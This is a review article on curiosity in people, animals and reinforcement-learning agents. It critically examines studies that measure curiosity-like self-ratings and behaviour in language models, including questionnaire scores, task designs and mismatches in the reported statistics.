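# Curiosity in language models: what behavioural studies measure and what they show

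## What counts as curiosity, and how is it measured in people and animals?

Curiosity is the wish to find things out for their own sake. Psychologists have studied it in people and animals for more than a century, and computer scientists have tried for decades to build some version of it into machines. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from an enormous amount of human writing. Curious people wrote much of it, so it is not surprising that a model can sound curious. Researchers have only recently begun to ask whether models also act curious, by asking questions they don't need to ask, trying unfamiliar options, looking into odd findings, or taking an interest in the person they are talking to.

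"Curiosity-like behaviour" is a cautious term for observable seeking of information, novelty or knowledge of others, with no claim about inner experience. A drive is a lasting internal disposition that makes an agent seek something for its own sake, across situations and even when that means giving something else up. Much of the debate about language models is over whether curiosity-like behaviour is evidence of a drive. Researchers long debated the same question about rats, monkeys and pigeons.

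Psychologists have never agreed on a definition of curiosity. In their 2023 review *Curiosity-driven exploration*, Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues saw growing agreement on only two points: curious behaviour involves seeking or reacting to information, and it does not aim at a further goal. The second point is hard to establish by observation. In *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, Kidd and Hayden (2015) describe a monkey that solves a colour puzzle to get a look at its surroundings. The monkey may be curious, it may assume that the view will tell it something useful, or evolution may have favoured monkeys that look around whenever they can. Kidd and Hayden define curiosity roughly, as a drive state for information, and leave distinguishing these motives to later work.

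### Arousal and the information gap

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who did much to shape the modern study of curiosity, explained it in terms of arousal, meaning how awake, alert or excited an animal is. Berlyne (1970), in *Curiosidad y exploracion*, the Spanish translation of a 1966 article in *Science*, argued that novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity raise arousal because they involve a comparison. A novel thing differs from what the animal has met before, a surprising thing differs from what it expected, and a complex or incongruous thing has parts that do not fit together easily. An animal that lacks the information to make sense of such a thing is uncomfortable, and it investigates until the discomfort passes. Berlyne used the word "curiosity" only for this uncomfortable state. He called a bored animal's search for any kind of stimulation "diversive exploration".

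Berlyne's experiments give some reason to distinguish curiosity from liking. He showed people pairs of figures, one simpler and one more complex, and asked which they wanted to see again. People who had seen the figures for a second or less asked for the complex one. Those who had looked for three seconds or more, long enough to take everything in, tended to ask for the simpler one. Berlyne supposed that they were no longer curious and were choosing the figure they liked more.

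On this account, arousal also has a best level, so a stimulus can be too novel. Berlyne tested the idea on rats that could press a bar to trigger either a familiar or a novel stimulus. In a fifteen-minute session, rats injected with salt water pressed an average of 11.7 times for the novel stimulus and 4.8 times for the familiar one. Rats given methamphetamine, which raises arousal, preferred the familiar stimulus, pressing an average of 9.0 times for it and 3.9 times for the novel one.

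Tests of curiosity often fail to distinguish novelty from surprise. Modirshanechi and colleagues separate the two with strings of letters. In the repeating string AAABAAAB..., B is rarer than A and so less familiar, but anyone who has spotted the pattern expects each B. In a random string with the same proportions, B is just as rare but also surprising. An agent that picks B in the random string but ignores it in the repeating one is responding to surprise rather than rarity.

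Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, moved the cause of curiosity from the object to the person observing it. He described curiosity as a form of deprivation that sets in when someone perceives a gap in their knowledge. An information gap is the difference between what an agent knows and what it notices it does not know, so a person wholly ignorant of a field is not curious about it, while someone who has read the first half of a detective story is very curious about the rest. Kidd and Hayden compare the process to hunger, since a little information increases curiosity, as a first taste increases appetite, and enough information satisfies it.

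The account predicts that curiosity depends on confidence, and a 2009 experiment by Kang and colleagues, which Kidd and Hayden describe, supports this. People read trivia questions and rated how sure they were of the answer and how curious they were to see it. They were least curious when they had no idea of the answer or were certain of it, and most curious when they had some idea but lacked confidence. In that state, they would even pay to see answers that they could have had for free after the session. Researchers still disagree about whether curiosity is pleasant. Kang's brain scans showed activity in regions that respond to the anticipation of reward, whereas a 2012 study with blurred photographs found activity in regions that respond to unpleasant conditions.

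Berlyne and Loewenstein were both mainly describing a state, which begins when a question arises and ends when the answer arrives. This state can have effects beyond the question. In an experiment by Gruber and colleagues, also described in Kidd and Hayden's review, people saw photographs of strangers' faces while waiting for trivia answers, and they later remembered the faces better if they had been very curious about the question. A trait is how readily a person tends to become curious over months and years. A single burst of question-asking is evidence of a state at most. To show a trait or a drive, a researcher has to find the same tendency again on another day and in another setting.

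### Paying for useless information

Most information is useful, so seeking it does not necessarily show curiosity. A shopper who compares prices before buying, for example, may only want to save money. Experimenters therefore look for cases where people or animals seek non-instrumental information, which cannot improve any reward they will receive. In the strictest test, the person or animal must give something up to get it.

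In the usual experiment, an animal chooses between two options, waits some seconds, and then receives either food or nothing. One option immediately shows a signal that reveals whether food is coming, while the other shows a signal unrelated to the outcome. Because the animal has already chosen, it cannot use the information to change what it receives.

Monkeys reliably choose the option that gives them advance information about a reward, even when the wait is only 2.25 seconds. By varying the amounts of juice on offer, Hayden and two co-workers estimated that two monkeys valued this information at about 25% of the value of the reward. Starlings gave up far more food for information. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) found that the birds preferred an option that delivered food on 5% of trials, with an early signal, to one that delivered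 it on 50% without an early signal. This strong preference disappeared when the signal came only just before the outcome. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the behaviour as a good foraging rule applied in an artificial setting. In the wild, they argue, a predator that learns early that its prey has escaped can save time by abandoning the chase.

An animal may also prefer the informative option because it likes signals of good news, rather than because it wants information. A signal that always comes before food becomes attractive, just as a dog comes to like the rattle of its lead. If this signal attracts the animal more than the signal for "no food" repels it, the animal will prefer the informative option overall. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024), in *To know or not to know?*, reviewed the evidence and found that it differs by species. Rats still preferred the informative option when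 experimenters removed the obvious signal for food, but pigeons lost interest when the only clear signal was for bad news. Both motives seem to operate in people, and Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, treat the desire to fill a gap in knowledge and the desire to savour good news as separate sources of demand for information.

Goldfish can be used to test the good-news explanation because they learn by association, as birds and mammals do. If associative learning alone produces the preference for information, goldfish should show it too. In *Do goldfish like to be informed?*, Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) trained eight fish to choose by swimming into one of two zones of a tank. Either choice led to a five-second wait and a 50% chance of a food pellet. On the informative side, a coloured circle showed at once whether food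 was coming, while on the other side the circles were unrelated to the outcome. Each fish made more than 500 choices over thirty days, and as a group they developed no preference.

The fish had learned what the circles meant. When the circle for "no food" appeared, they swam away from the feeder, and in a later test they chose it only 17% of the time over a circle that signalled even odds of food. Ajuwon and colleagues conclude that learning by association is not enough to produce a preference for advance information, so species that do have this preference may have something more like curiosity. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, because the fish did not prefer the circle that guaranteed food to the circles with even odds, and good news may therefore have had little appeal for them. The study also tested only eight fish, and the five-second wait may have been too short.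 Both options gave the same reward, so the experiment did not test whether fish would give up any food for advance information.

Social curiosity means seeking information about what others think, feel or do. In *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions* (2025), Lewis, Ritov and colleagues gave sixteen chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda a minute each with two boxes. One held a dispenser that released jackfruit seeds every fifteen seconds. The other held a tablet that either played a video of chimpanzees in conflict or stayed blank, so the animals had to leave the seeds to watch it. They spent 40.3 seconds away from the seeds when the video was playing and 35.1 seconds when it was not. Most of the interest in the screen came from the males, who spent 7.6 seconds at the tablet with the video on and 1.7 seconds with it off. The females spent no more time at the tablet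 when the video was playing.

Thirty-two children had half a minute with a similar pair of boxes, which offered marbles and a video of either two children together or one child alone. Four-year-olds stayed away from the marbles longer for the social scene (11.8 seconds) than for the child alone (7.7 seconds). Five- and six-year-olds did the reverse, at 10.3 and 16.1 seconds. So only the male chimpanzees and the youngest children showed evidence of being willing to give up rewards for social information. The chimpanzee result is also uncertain, because they were choosing between a video with sound and a blank screen and might have liked any film with sound.

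Another design holds the reward constant and varies only the surprise. Smith, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Curiosity in Kea Parrots and Human Children*, taught three-year-old children and kea, a New Zealand parrot known for being inquisitive, to push a tool into a box that released a treat. On some trials the experimenters secretly disabled the mechanism and handed over the treat anyway. The children peeked inside more often when the box had failed. The kea peeked more than the children overall, but no more often after a failure than after a success, so they did not seem to be investigating what had gone wrong.

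### Asking people directly

Most research on curiosity as a trait relies on adults' answers to questions about themselves. Kashdan, Disabato and colleagues (2020) published a standard questionnaire, a shorter version of an earlier scale, in *The Five-Dimensional Curiosity Scale Revised (5DCR)*. People rate each of its 24 statements from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 7 ("completely describes me"), with 4 as neutral. Despite its name, the questionnaire has six subscales of four statements each, because Kashdan and colleagues split social curiosity into an open kind and a covert kind.

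*Five-dimensional curiosity-scale (5DCR)* (Grüning and Lechner, 2022) reports results for 483 adults in the United Kingdom, 182 of whom filled in the scale again two weeks later. The last column of the table shows how closely their two sets of scores agreed (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none).

| Subscale | Example statement | Average (1–7) | Agreement after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joyous exploration | "I find it fascinating to learn new information." | 4.8 | .72 |
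| Deprivation sensitivity | "I work relentlessly at problems that I feel must be solved." | 4.4 | .67 |
| Stress tolerance (reverse-scored) | "I cannot handle the stress that comes from entering uncertain situations." | 4.3 | .64 |
| Social curiosity, general | "I like finding out why people behave the way they do." | 4.7 | .76 |
| Social curiosity, covert | "When around other people, I like listening to their conversations." | 4.2 | .69 |
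| Thrill seeking | "Risk-taking is exciting to me." | 3.7 | .72 |

The deprivation subscale covers the discomfort of not knowing that Loewenstein described, while joyous exploration covers the pleasant side of curiosity. Thrill seeking means a willingness to accept risk or uncertainty for a new experience. Stress tolerance matters because a person who wants to know something but cannot bear uncertainty will not go and look. Ratings on that subscale are reversed, with a 7 counted as 1, a 6 as 2, and so on, so that a higher score means more tolerance.

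The agreement figures are what one would hope to see for a trait, which should be steady but far from fixed. The scale still relies on self-report, with people rating how well each description fits them. Grüning and Lechner found modest correlations between several subscales and a measure of social desirability, the habit of answering in a way that looks good. Many of the statements also presuppose sleepless nights, free time and unpredictable friends, which is awkward when researchers give the scale to a language model.

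### Curiosity as a reward signal

Computer scientists needed a definition of curiosity that they could program. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a number called a reward when things go well, and adjusts itself to collect more. This works poorly when rewards are rare. An agent in a large maze with one prize at the end may wander for a long time without any signal of how well it is doing. One remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the agent receives for learning or for encountering something new, whether or not it succeeds at the task.

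*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) traces how the definition of this reward changed. In early versions, the agent predicted what it would observe next and earned a reward equal to its prediction error, so it went where it understood least. This reward is close to Berlyne's surprise, and it has a flaw that researchers call the noisy TV problem.

Suppose an agent is in a room with a box and a television. The box has ten lamps that light up in a fixed order, which the agent can learn. The television switches at random among ten equally likely channels. On each visit to one of them, the agent guesses many times which lamp or channel will come next, and its error is the share of guesses it gets wrong. At the television, the agent can guess correctly at most one time in ten on average, so its average error there stays at 0.9. The other numbers in this example are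 invented.

| Visit | Error at lamps | Error at TV | Progress at lamps | Progress at TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.9 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0 |

If the reward is the error, five visits to the lamps give a total reward of 1.9 and five visits to the television give 4.5, so the agent ends up staying at the television and learning nothing. Researchers therefore changed the reward to learning progress, the fall in error from one visit to the next. With this reward, the lamps yield 0.9 in total and the television yields nothing. Once the agent has mastered the lamps, they yield nothing either, so it has a reason to look for something else. But a real agent must estimate its error from a limited number of guesses, so a run of lucky guesses at the television will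 look like progress for a while.

The learning-progress account also fits how babies pay attention. Kidd and two colleagues showed seven- and eight-month-olds sequences of objects popping out of boxes and recorded when they looked away. The babies were most likely to lose interest when the next event was either very predictable or very surprising. A learner has least to gain in these cases, because it either already knows what will happen or cannot yet make sense of what it sees.

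Other intrinsic rewards include empowerment, which is the number of further possibilities that an action opens up. An agent seeking empowerment would rather pick up a key than a pebble. But learning progress captures what most of the field now means by curiosity, which is that an agent improves its model of the world through interaction and chooses actions because they should improve that model. Amayuelas and colleagues judge that today's language-model agents do not meet that standard.

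### How language models work

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a vast collection of text. To write, the system picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

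A language model's choices are partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random they are. Say a model must choose a door and gives "red" a probability of 60%, "blue" 30% and "green" 10%. At a temperature of 1, the system uses these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become about 78, 20 and 2%, and at 2 they become about 47, 33 and 19%. (The system raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.) The model therefore opens the green door nearly twice as often at 2 as at 1, but because of the setting rather than any greater interest in that door. An experimenter who wants to demonstrate curiosity has to rule out this kind of noise.

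A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Information from a conversation is held in the model's context, the text it is currently working from, and is lost with that context unless another program saves it. Learning progress, which is easy to measure in an agent that retrains itself after every visit, is therefore much harder to define for a chatbot.

A newly pretrained model will continue any text in whatever voice the text suggests. Developers then train it on sample conversations, people's ratings of its answers and tasks with checkable results, and the assistant's behaviour is largely a product of this later stage. If raters like follow-up questions, the model will learn to ask them. A user can shift its behaviour further with a persona prompt, an instruction to play a certain kind of character. With the same weights, a model can answer as a fearless explorer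 in one conversation and a cautious accountant in the next, so a score from a single prompt may reflect the prompt as much as the model.

On its own, a model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers put it inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model writes a request to open a file, the scaffold opens the file and adds the contents to the context, and the model writes its next request. Scaffolds matter for the study of curiosity because they can create situations where an agent has to give something up to get information. For example, an agent with twenty steps to finish a job might use three of them to read a file it does not need, leaving seventeen for the job.

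## What do models score on tests made for human curiosity?

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Did Apple Fall*, gave nine language models from 2024 and 2025 a 24-statement curiosity questionnaire that Kashdan and colleagues wrote for people. They then used three tasks adapted from experiments on people to see whether the models acted as they had described themselves. The models rated themselves as keener than people to learn and less keen on thrills, and their behaviour in the tasks seemed to match. Wang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the models have no intrinsic trait of curiosity, and that the pattern comes from imitating human data and from safety training.

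### Ratings on the questionnaire

Each prompt contained one statement, such as "I view challenging situations as an opportunity to grow and learn", and the model rated how well it fitted on the scale from 1 to 7. Wang and colleagues report 100 repeats per model. The table gives the average ratings, with two samples of people at the bottom. (In a name such as Llama3-8B, the last number is the model's size in billions of weights.)

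| | Joyous exploration | Deprivation sensitivity | Stress tolerance | Thrill seeking | Social, general | Social, covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.58 | 6.20 | 4.40 | 4.71 | 6.25 | 5.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.08 | 4.90 | 3.45 | 1.58 | 4.88 | 2.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.00 | 5.94 | 3.92 | 4.38 | 6.01 | 5.53 |
| Llama3-8B | 5.60 | 5.45 | 3.75 | 4.18 | 5.28 | 3.60 |
| Gemma3-12B | 6.75 | 6.23 | 3.98 | 4.58 | 6.25 | 5.00 |
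| InternLM3-8B | 5.58 | 5.58 | 4.33 | 4.13 | 5.80 | 4.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.25 | 5.60 | 4.18 | 4.40 | 5.50 | 4.15 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.03 | 4.93 | 3.88 | 4.32 | 5.00 | 4.45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.65 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4.06 | 4.60 | 4.10 |
| People, US | 5.03 | 4.54 | 5.36 | 4.93 | 4.86 | 4.16 |
| People, UK | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 4.2 |

Wang and colleagues compared the models only with the Americans, who appear to be the 483 working adults in one of Kashdan and colleagues' surveys. On joyous exploration, no model scored below the Americans' average of 5.03, and GPT-4o averaged 6.58. On thrill seeking, every model scored below the Americans' average of 4.93, and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1.58.

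The thrill-seeking result depends on which human sample the models are compared with. The British adults surveyed by Grüning and Lechner averaged only 3.7, and eight of the nine models scored higher than that. The Americans were younger (36 on average, compared with 44), and younger people like thrills more, but even the British 18-to-30-year-olds averaged only 4.48. The stress tolerance result also depends on the sample. All nine models scored about a point or more below the Americans, but most were close to the British average. Only the scores for joyous exploration and deprivation sensitivity are high compared with both samples.

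Gemini's thrill-seeking score of 1.58 may come from taking the statements literally rather than from a dislike of thrills, and the questionnaire cannot distinguish between these explanations. Two of the four statements are about doing slightly scary things in one's free time and preferring unpredictable friends. A model has neither free time nor friends, so it could truthfully answer 1 to both.

A bias toward answers that make the respondent look good could explain part of the pattern. In the British survey, people with more of this bias scored higher on joyous exploration (a correlation of .18, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship) and lower on thrill seeking (−.25). Chat models could easily pick up a similar bias from training on people's ratings. But people with more of this bias also scored higher on stress tolerance (.24), where the models scored low, and no differently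 on deprivation sensitivity, where the models scored high.

The averages also don't show how much a model's answers varied. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 3.92 on stress tolerance, near the middle of the 1-to-7 scale, but nearly all its answers must have been 1s and 7s. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 2.98, and the largest possible on that scale is about 3. Gemini's ratings varied almost as much on several subscales.

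Some of this may come from changes in the prompt. In an earlier version of *Why Did Apple Fall To The Ground*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) say they varied the verbs, the order of the scale and the language. They also report ten repeats instead of 100, yet the table of scores is the same in both versions. The averages suggest that ten is correct. Four statements rated ten times make 40 ratings, so each average must be a multiple of 0.025, and 50 of the 54 model averages fit this after rounding. With 400 ratings, only about 32 would be expected to fit by chance.

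### How far the models are from people

To compare the subscales, Wang and colleagues use Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

d = (model's average − people's average) / s

Wang and colleagues define s as the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread of both groups. On joyous exploration, GPT-4o averages 6.58 with a standard deviation of 0.49, and humans average 5.03 with a standard deviation of 1.35. If the two groups have equal weight, s is the square root of (0.49² + 1.35²)/2, or about 1.02, and d is about 1.5. Wang and colleagues report 1.14. They seem to have divided the difference in averages, 1.55, by the human standard deviation alone, which gives 1.15, and rounding explains the remaining 0.01.

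The human standard deviation is arguably the better choice, because a pooled figure mixes differences between people with variation between repeated runs of one model. Using the human figure also makes d easy to interpret. GPT-4o's average is a little more than one standard deviation above the average American's, which would put it above about 87% of Americans if their scores follow a bell curve.

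Wang and colleagues chart d for eight of the models, which makes 48 values. Recalculating them from the averages and the human standard deviations gives nearly the same result in 43 cases. The other five do not match:

| Model and subscale | Average in the score table | d from that average | d in the chart | Average that the charted d implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, thrill seeking | 4.71 | −0.15 | +0.44 | 5.57 |
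| DeepSeek-V3.1, thrill seeking | 4.38 | −0.38 | +0.30 | 5.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, deprivation sensitivity | 5.94 | 1.07 | 3.36 | 8.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, social (general) | 6.01 | 0.83 | 1.54 | 7.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, thrill seeking | 4.06 | −0.60 | −0.64 | 4.00 |

The value of 3.36 is impossible, because even a model that answered 7 every time would score only (7 − 4.54)/1.31, or 1.88. All four averages that are inconsistent with ten repeats are also in this table, so the scores and the chart may come from different versions of the data.

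The mismatch matters most for thrill seeking, where Wang and colleagues write that d is consistently negative but their chart shows two positive values. If the chart is right, GPT-4o and DeepSeek rated themselves higher on thrill seeking than the Americans rated themselves.

### Whether the answers hang together

Averaging four statements makes sense only if they measure the same thing. McDonald's omega estimates how much of the variation in a subscale's total comes from something that all its statements share:

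ω = (sum of λ)² / [(sum of λ)² + sum of θ]

Here λ is a statement's loading, or how closely the answers to it follow the shared factor, and θ is the leftover variation, 1 − λ². In the British survey, the loadings for stress tolerance were .68, .85, .91 and .81. Their sum is 3.25, which squared is 10.56, and the leftover variation sums to 1.33. So ω is 10.56/(10.56 + 1.33), or .89, close to the .90 that Grüning and Lechner report. Wang and colleagues use .8 as the borderline for a reliable scale.

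Wang and colleagues calculated omega for six of the models. Omega reached .8 on all six subscales for people, but in only 11 of 36 cases for models. Gemini's values ranged from .29 to .61. They take this as a sign that the models' ratings come from matching patterns in human data rather than from a stable inner state.

Omega is a poor tool for this purpose. In a survey, it is high when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others, so it depends on differences between people. When a single model answers repeatedly, the only differences are between its own runs, and a perfectly steady model would have none. DeepSeek rated every joyous exploration statement 7 in every run, so omega has no meaningful value there, although Wang and colleagues report 1.000. A low omega may mean that a model is erratic, or only that a steady model's small variations are uncorrelated across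 statements.

### Missing letters

In the first task, a model saw a nine-letter word with two or four letters missing and tried to complete it to earn a bonus. It could then ask to see the right answer. Wang and colleagues used 60 words and repeated each one ten times. In the 2025 version, they report that models asked to see the answer in 70 to 80% of cases, while people did so in 37.8%.

They treat looking as curiosity because, they write, it does not affect any reward. But according to the prompt in their appendix, the model loses part of its bonus if it looks. Giving up a real reward would make the test stricter, as it does when a monkey gives up juice for advance information. This bonus, however, existed only as a word in the prompt, and the model could not spend it, so we can't know whether losing part of it was a sacrifice. The human figure also comes from published research, so the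 people had not answered the same prompt.

The wording of the options is a bigger problem. A model could ask for the answer by replying "Very need, tell me the answer now" or by choosing a milder version. To decline, it had to say that it might know or did know the answer, which meant expressing some confidence in its guess. No option covered being unsure but not caring about the answer, or being sure but still wanting to check.

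Suppose that models and people both look whenever they are unsure and never otherwise. If models are unsure about 75% of the words and people about 38%, the task produces roughly the reported result, although models and people want information equally. (Those two percentages are invented.)

Models may well be less sure than people. They read text as tokens, which often span several letters, and this makes spelling puzzles harder. The prompt also includes a warning that the model's answer may be wrong, which may be justified. Wang and colleagues' example, A - - I - A - L E, fits both "admirable" and "available", although the prompt states that there is only one correct answer. A better experiment would have the model report its confidence separately, then compare how often models and people look when they are equally sure.

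### Submarine windows

The second task is adapted from a game that the psychologists Jirout and Klahr designed to study children's scientific curiosity. In the game, the model is in a submarine with two windows and chooses one to open. For each window, it is given the fish it will see, a set of two to six possible fish, or only a question mark. Its choices affect which pair of windows comes next, and it scores higher the more uncertainty it accepts.

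Every model scored below the human participants. Llama3-8B came closest, with a gap of 15%, while InternLM3-8B hardly ever chose the uncertain window. The human scores probably come from children, since the original game was designed for them.

Wang and colleagues call this thrill seeking, but neither window hides anything dangerous, and the worst outcome is an ordinary fish. Jirout and Klahr used the game to measure interest in the unknown, which is very close to what the missing-letters task is supposed to measure. On this reading, the two results conflict, because the models seem to seek unknown information in one task and avoid it in the other.

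A model could get both the high score on missing letters and the low score on submarine windows by being cautious, without being curious. A cautious model checks an answer that may be wrong, and it picks the window whose contents it already knows.

### Talking to a stranger

To measure social curiosity, Wang and colleagues had each model chat with a stranger for ten rounds, and repeated this ten times. Another model played the stranger (Grok-3 according to the paper's main text, GPT-4 according to its appendix). The stranger had a random Myers-Briggs personality type, one of sixteen, and dropped hints about it. Afterwards the tested model had to guess the type.

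Each model's score was the number of questions it asked about the stranger's personal information. GPT-4o and Gemini asked more than people do. The Gemma, InternLM and Qwen models asked about as many as people do, and DeepSeek and Llama asked slightly fewer.

Wang and colleagues counted only the conversations in which the model guessed the type correctly, so that a model could not score highly by asking many irrelevant questions. This filter probably raises the scores, because a model that asks few questions learns less and is more likely to guess wrong, and conversations with wrong guesses are excluded.

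Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model asks 12 questions in each of five conversations and guesses correctly in four of them. In another five, it asks 4 questions each and guesses correctly in one. It averages 8 questions per conversation, but 10.4 when only the conversations with correct guesses are counted. The filter also leaves fewer than ten conversations for any model that makes mistakes, which is very little data for comparing models with people.

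### Comparing the ratings with the tasks

Wang and colleagues argue that the questionnaire and the tasks support each other, since in both of them the models come out high on information seeking and low on thrill seeking. This is true at most of the models as a group. For individual models the match is poor:

- Llama3-8B chose the uncertain window most often, but five of the other eight models gave themselves higher ratings for thrill seeking.
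- InternLM3-8B chose it least often, with a rating almost equal to Llama's. Gemini had by far the lowest rating.
- DeepSeek gave itself the highest rating for covert social curiosity and the third highest for the general kind, but asked fewer questions than people do.
- Gemini gave itself the lowest rating for covert social curiosity and the second lowest for the general kind, but asked more questions than people do.

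So a model's questionnaire score would have been a bad guide to how that model behaved in the tasks, even within the same study.

Wang and colleagues call the models' profiles stable when they compare the questionnaire with the tasks, but later describe the same patterns as often unstable across prompts. Both can be true if the average across the nine models stays similar while individual models change their answers, but that average is not a trait of any one model.

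Wang and colleagues also changed their overall conclusion between versions of the paper. In 2025, they wrote that models "generally exhibit stronger curiosity than humans". In 2026, with the same score table, they wrote that models have no stable, intrinsic trait of curiosity.

### Persona prompts and layers

Part of the evidence for the later conclusion comes from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Wang and colleagues gave it the questionnaire under different persona prompts, including "You are a curious student" and "Role play as a human with no emotions". The model's ratings changed substantially on all six subscales, and the researchers conclude that it has no fixed trait of curiosity.

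The experiment shows that a model's rating under one prompt is a poor predictor of its rating under another. It leaves open whether the model has any lasting traits, because an actor playing a robot would also fill in the questionnaire as a robot, despite having a personality of their own. Testing for lasting traits would require watching behaviour, for example by checking whether a model playing an emotionless character still looks up answers it does not need.

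Wang and colleagues also looked at how the rating forms inside Qwen2.5-7B. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which modifies the output of the one below. A final step turns the top layer's output into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies this step to a lower layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped there. The curiosity score stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and rose sharply only in the last four. Persona prompts changed the layers at which high scores appeared. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model adds curiosity late and that curiosity does not drive the whole computation.

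But the questionnaire's scale runs from 1 to 7, so a score near zero presumably means that the model was not yet giving much probability to any of those digits. Early layers often hold information in a form that the final step cannot decode, whatever the question is about. A simple control would be to ask the model how many days are in a week. If that answer also appears only in the last few layers, the late rise has nothing to do with curiosity.

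### Whether self-ratings predict behaviour

Other researchers have tested the link between self-ratings and behaviour more thoroughly, though for traits other than curiosity. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models questionnaires on self-control and the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They then gave the models tasks measuring risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty about their own confidence, and sycophancy, which here means changing an answer to agree with the user. For many of these traits and behaviours, research on people predicts how they should be related. Extraverts, for example, tend to take more risks.

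Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some large models did better. Across traits and tasks, the links ran in the human direction 68% of the time for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, but only Qwen3-235B's result was clearly better than chance.

Han and colleagues also tried persona prompts. Models told to be agreeable rated themselves as far more agreeable, but were hardly more likely to give in to a user. A persona with strong self-control did not reliably change risk-taking either. So the large changes in Qwen2.5-7B's curiosity ratings may have had little effect on what it would do.

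The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may help explain models' high curiosity ratings. Han and colleagues compared six models before and after this training. Afterwards the models rated themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and most of their ratings varied less between repeats. Openness is closely related to curiosity, and in the British survey it had the highest correlation with joyous exploration of any Big Five trait (.45). Assistant training therefore probably raises joyous exploration too, but Wang and colleagues did not test models from before that training.

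Even in people, broad personality traits predict particular actions only weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as how carefully they meant to turn over cards in a particular game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, intentions and behaviour had an average correlation of .40, which is within the usual range for people. This average excludes a stereotyping task, where the researchers expected a different pattern. Big Five ratings still predicted almost none of the models' behaviour.

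The match between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour mostly disappeared when the task came in a separate conversation from the questionnaire. In a shared conversation, a model can read its earlier answers and act consistently with them. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from .47 to −.07, and only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still behaved broadly as they had said they would. The correlation for honesty fell less, from .67 to .53, so some self-descriptions do carry over. Nobody has done the same test for curiosity. It would have to keep the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. Otherwise, the model might look up an answer only because it had just called itself curious.

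The trouble may be that questionnaires written for people cover the wrong things for models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five clear groups, with a reliability of at least .93 on a measure similar to omega. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to everyday prompts, and 151 people rated a sample for the five corresponding qualities.

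The models' self-ratings correlated only .09 on average with the people's ratings. The correlation was .10 for boldness, which covers originality and confidence and is probably the closest of the five traits to curiosity. Wordiness had the highest correlation, at .40, but with only 25 models even that could be chance.

Contreras compared different models with each other, which is how reliability measures are meant to be used, and found that their answers were highly consistent but mostly wrong about behaviour. So a high omega for every model in Wang and colleagues' study would not have shown that the curiosity ratings were accurate.

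The question format also mattered. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios with four possible responses, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the rating scales. The submarine game also involves a choice in an imagined scenario, so a model's decision there may be no better a guide to what it would do with real tools and a real task.

No one appears to have given the curiosity questionnaire to models from 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (Prama, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026), which asked 22 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits and compared their answers with people's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. The commercial models described themselves as a mixture of hero, angel, traditionalist and geek,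 and one of their closest matches was Data, the android from *Star Trek*. In this system the opposite of a traditionalist is an adventurer, so these newer models still seem to describe themselves as studious and unadventurous.

Prama and colleagues also reviewed developers' documents on how their models should behave, and found that the most common traits were being knowledgeable, competent and obedient. They argue that the training that shapes a model's behaviour also shapes its self-ratings, and that researchers should not treat those ratings as neutral measurements. A model trained to be knowledgeable and obedient would probably rate itself high on learning and low on thrill-seeking, whether or not it ever sought out anything new.

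## Do models explore well when exploring pays?

In 2024, most language models explored badly even when exploring would have increased their rewards. By late 2026, the best ones could work out the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical person. Researchers measured this change with games in which information helps the player win, so the results measure skill at exploring rather than curiosity.

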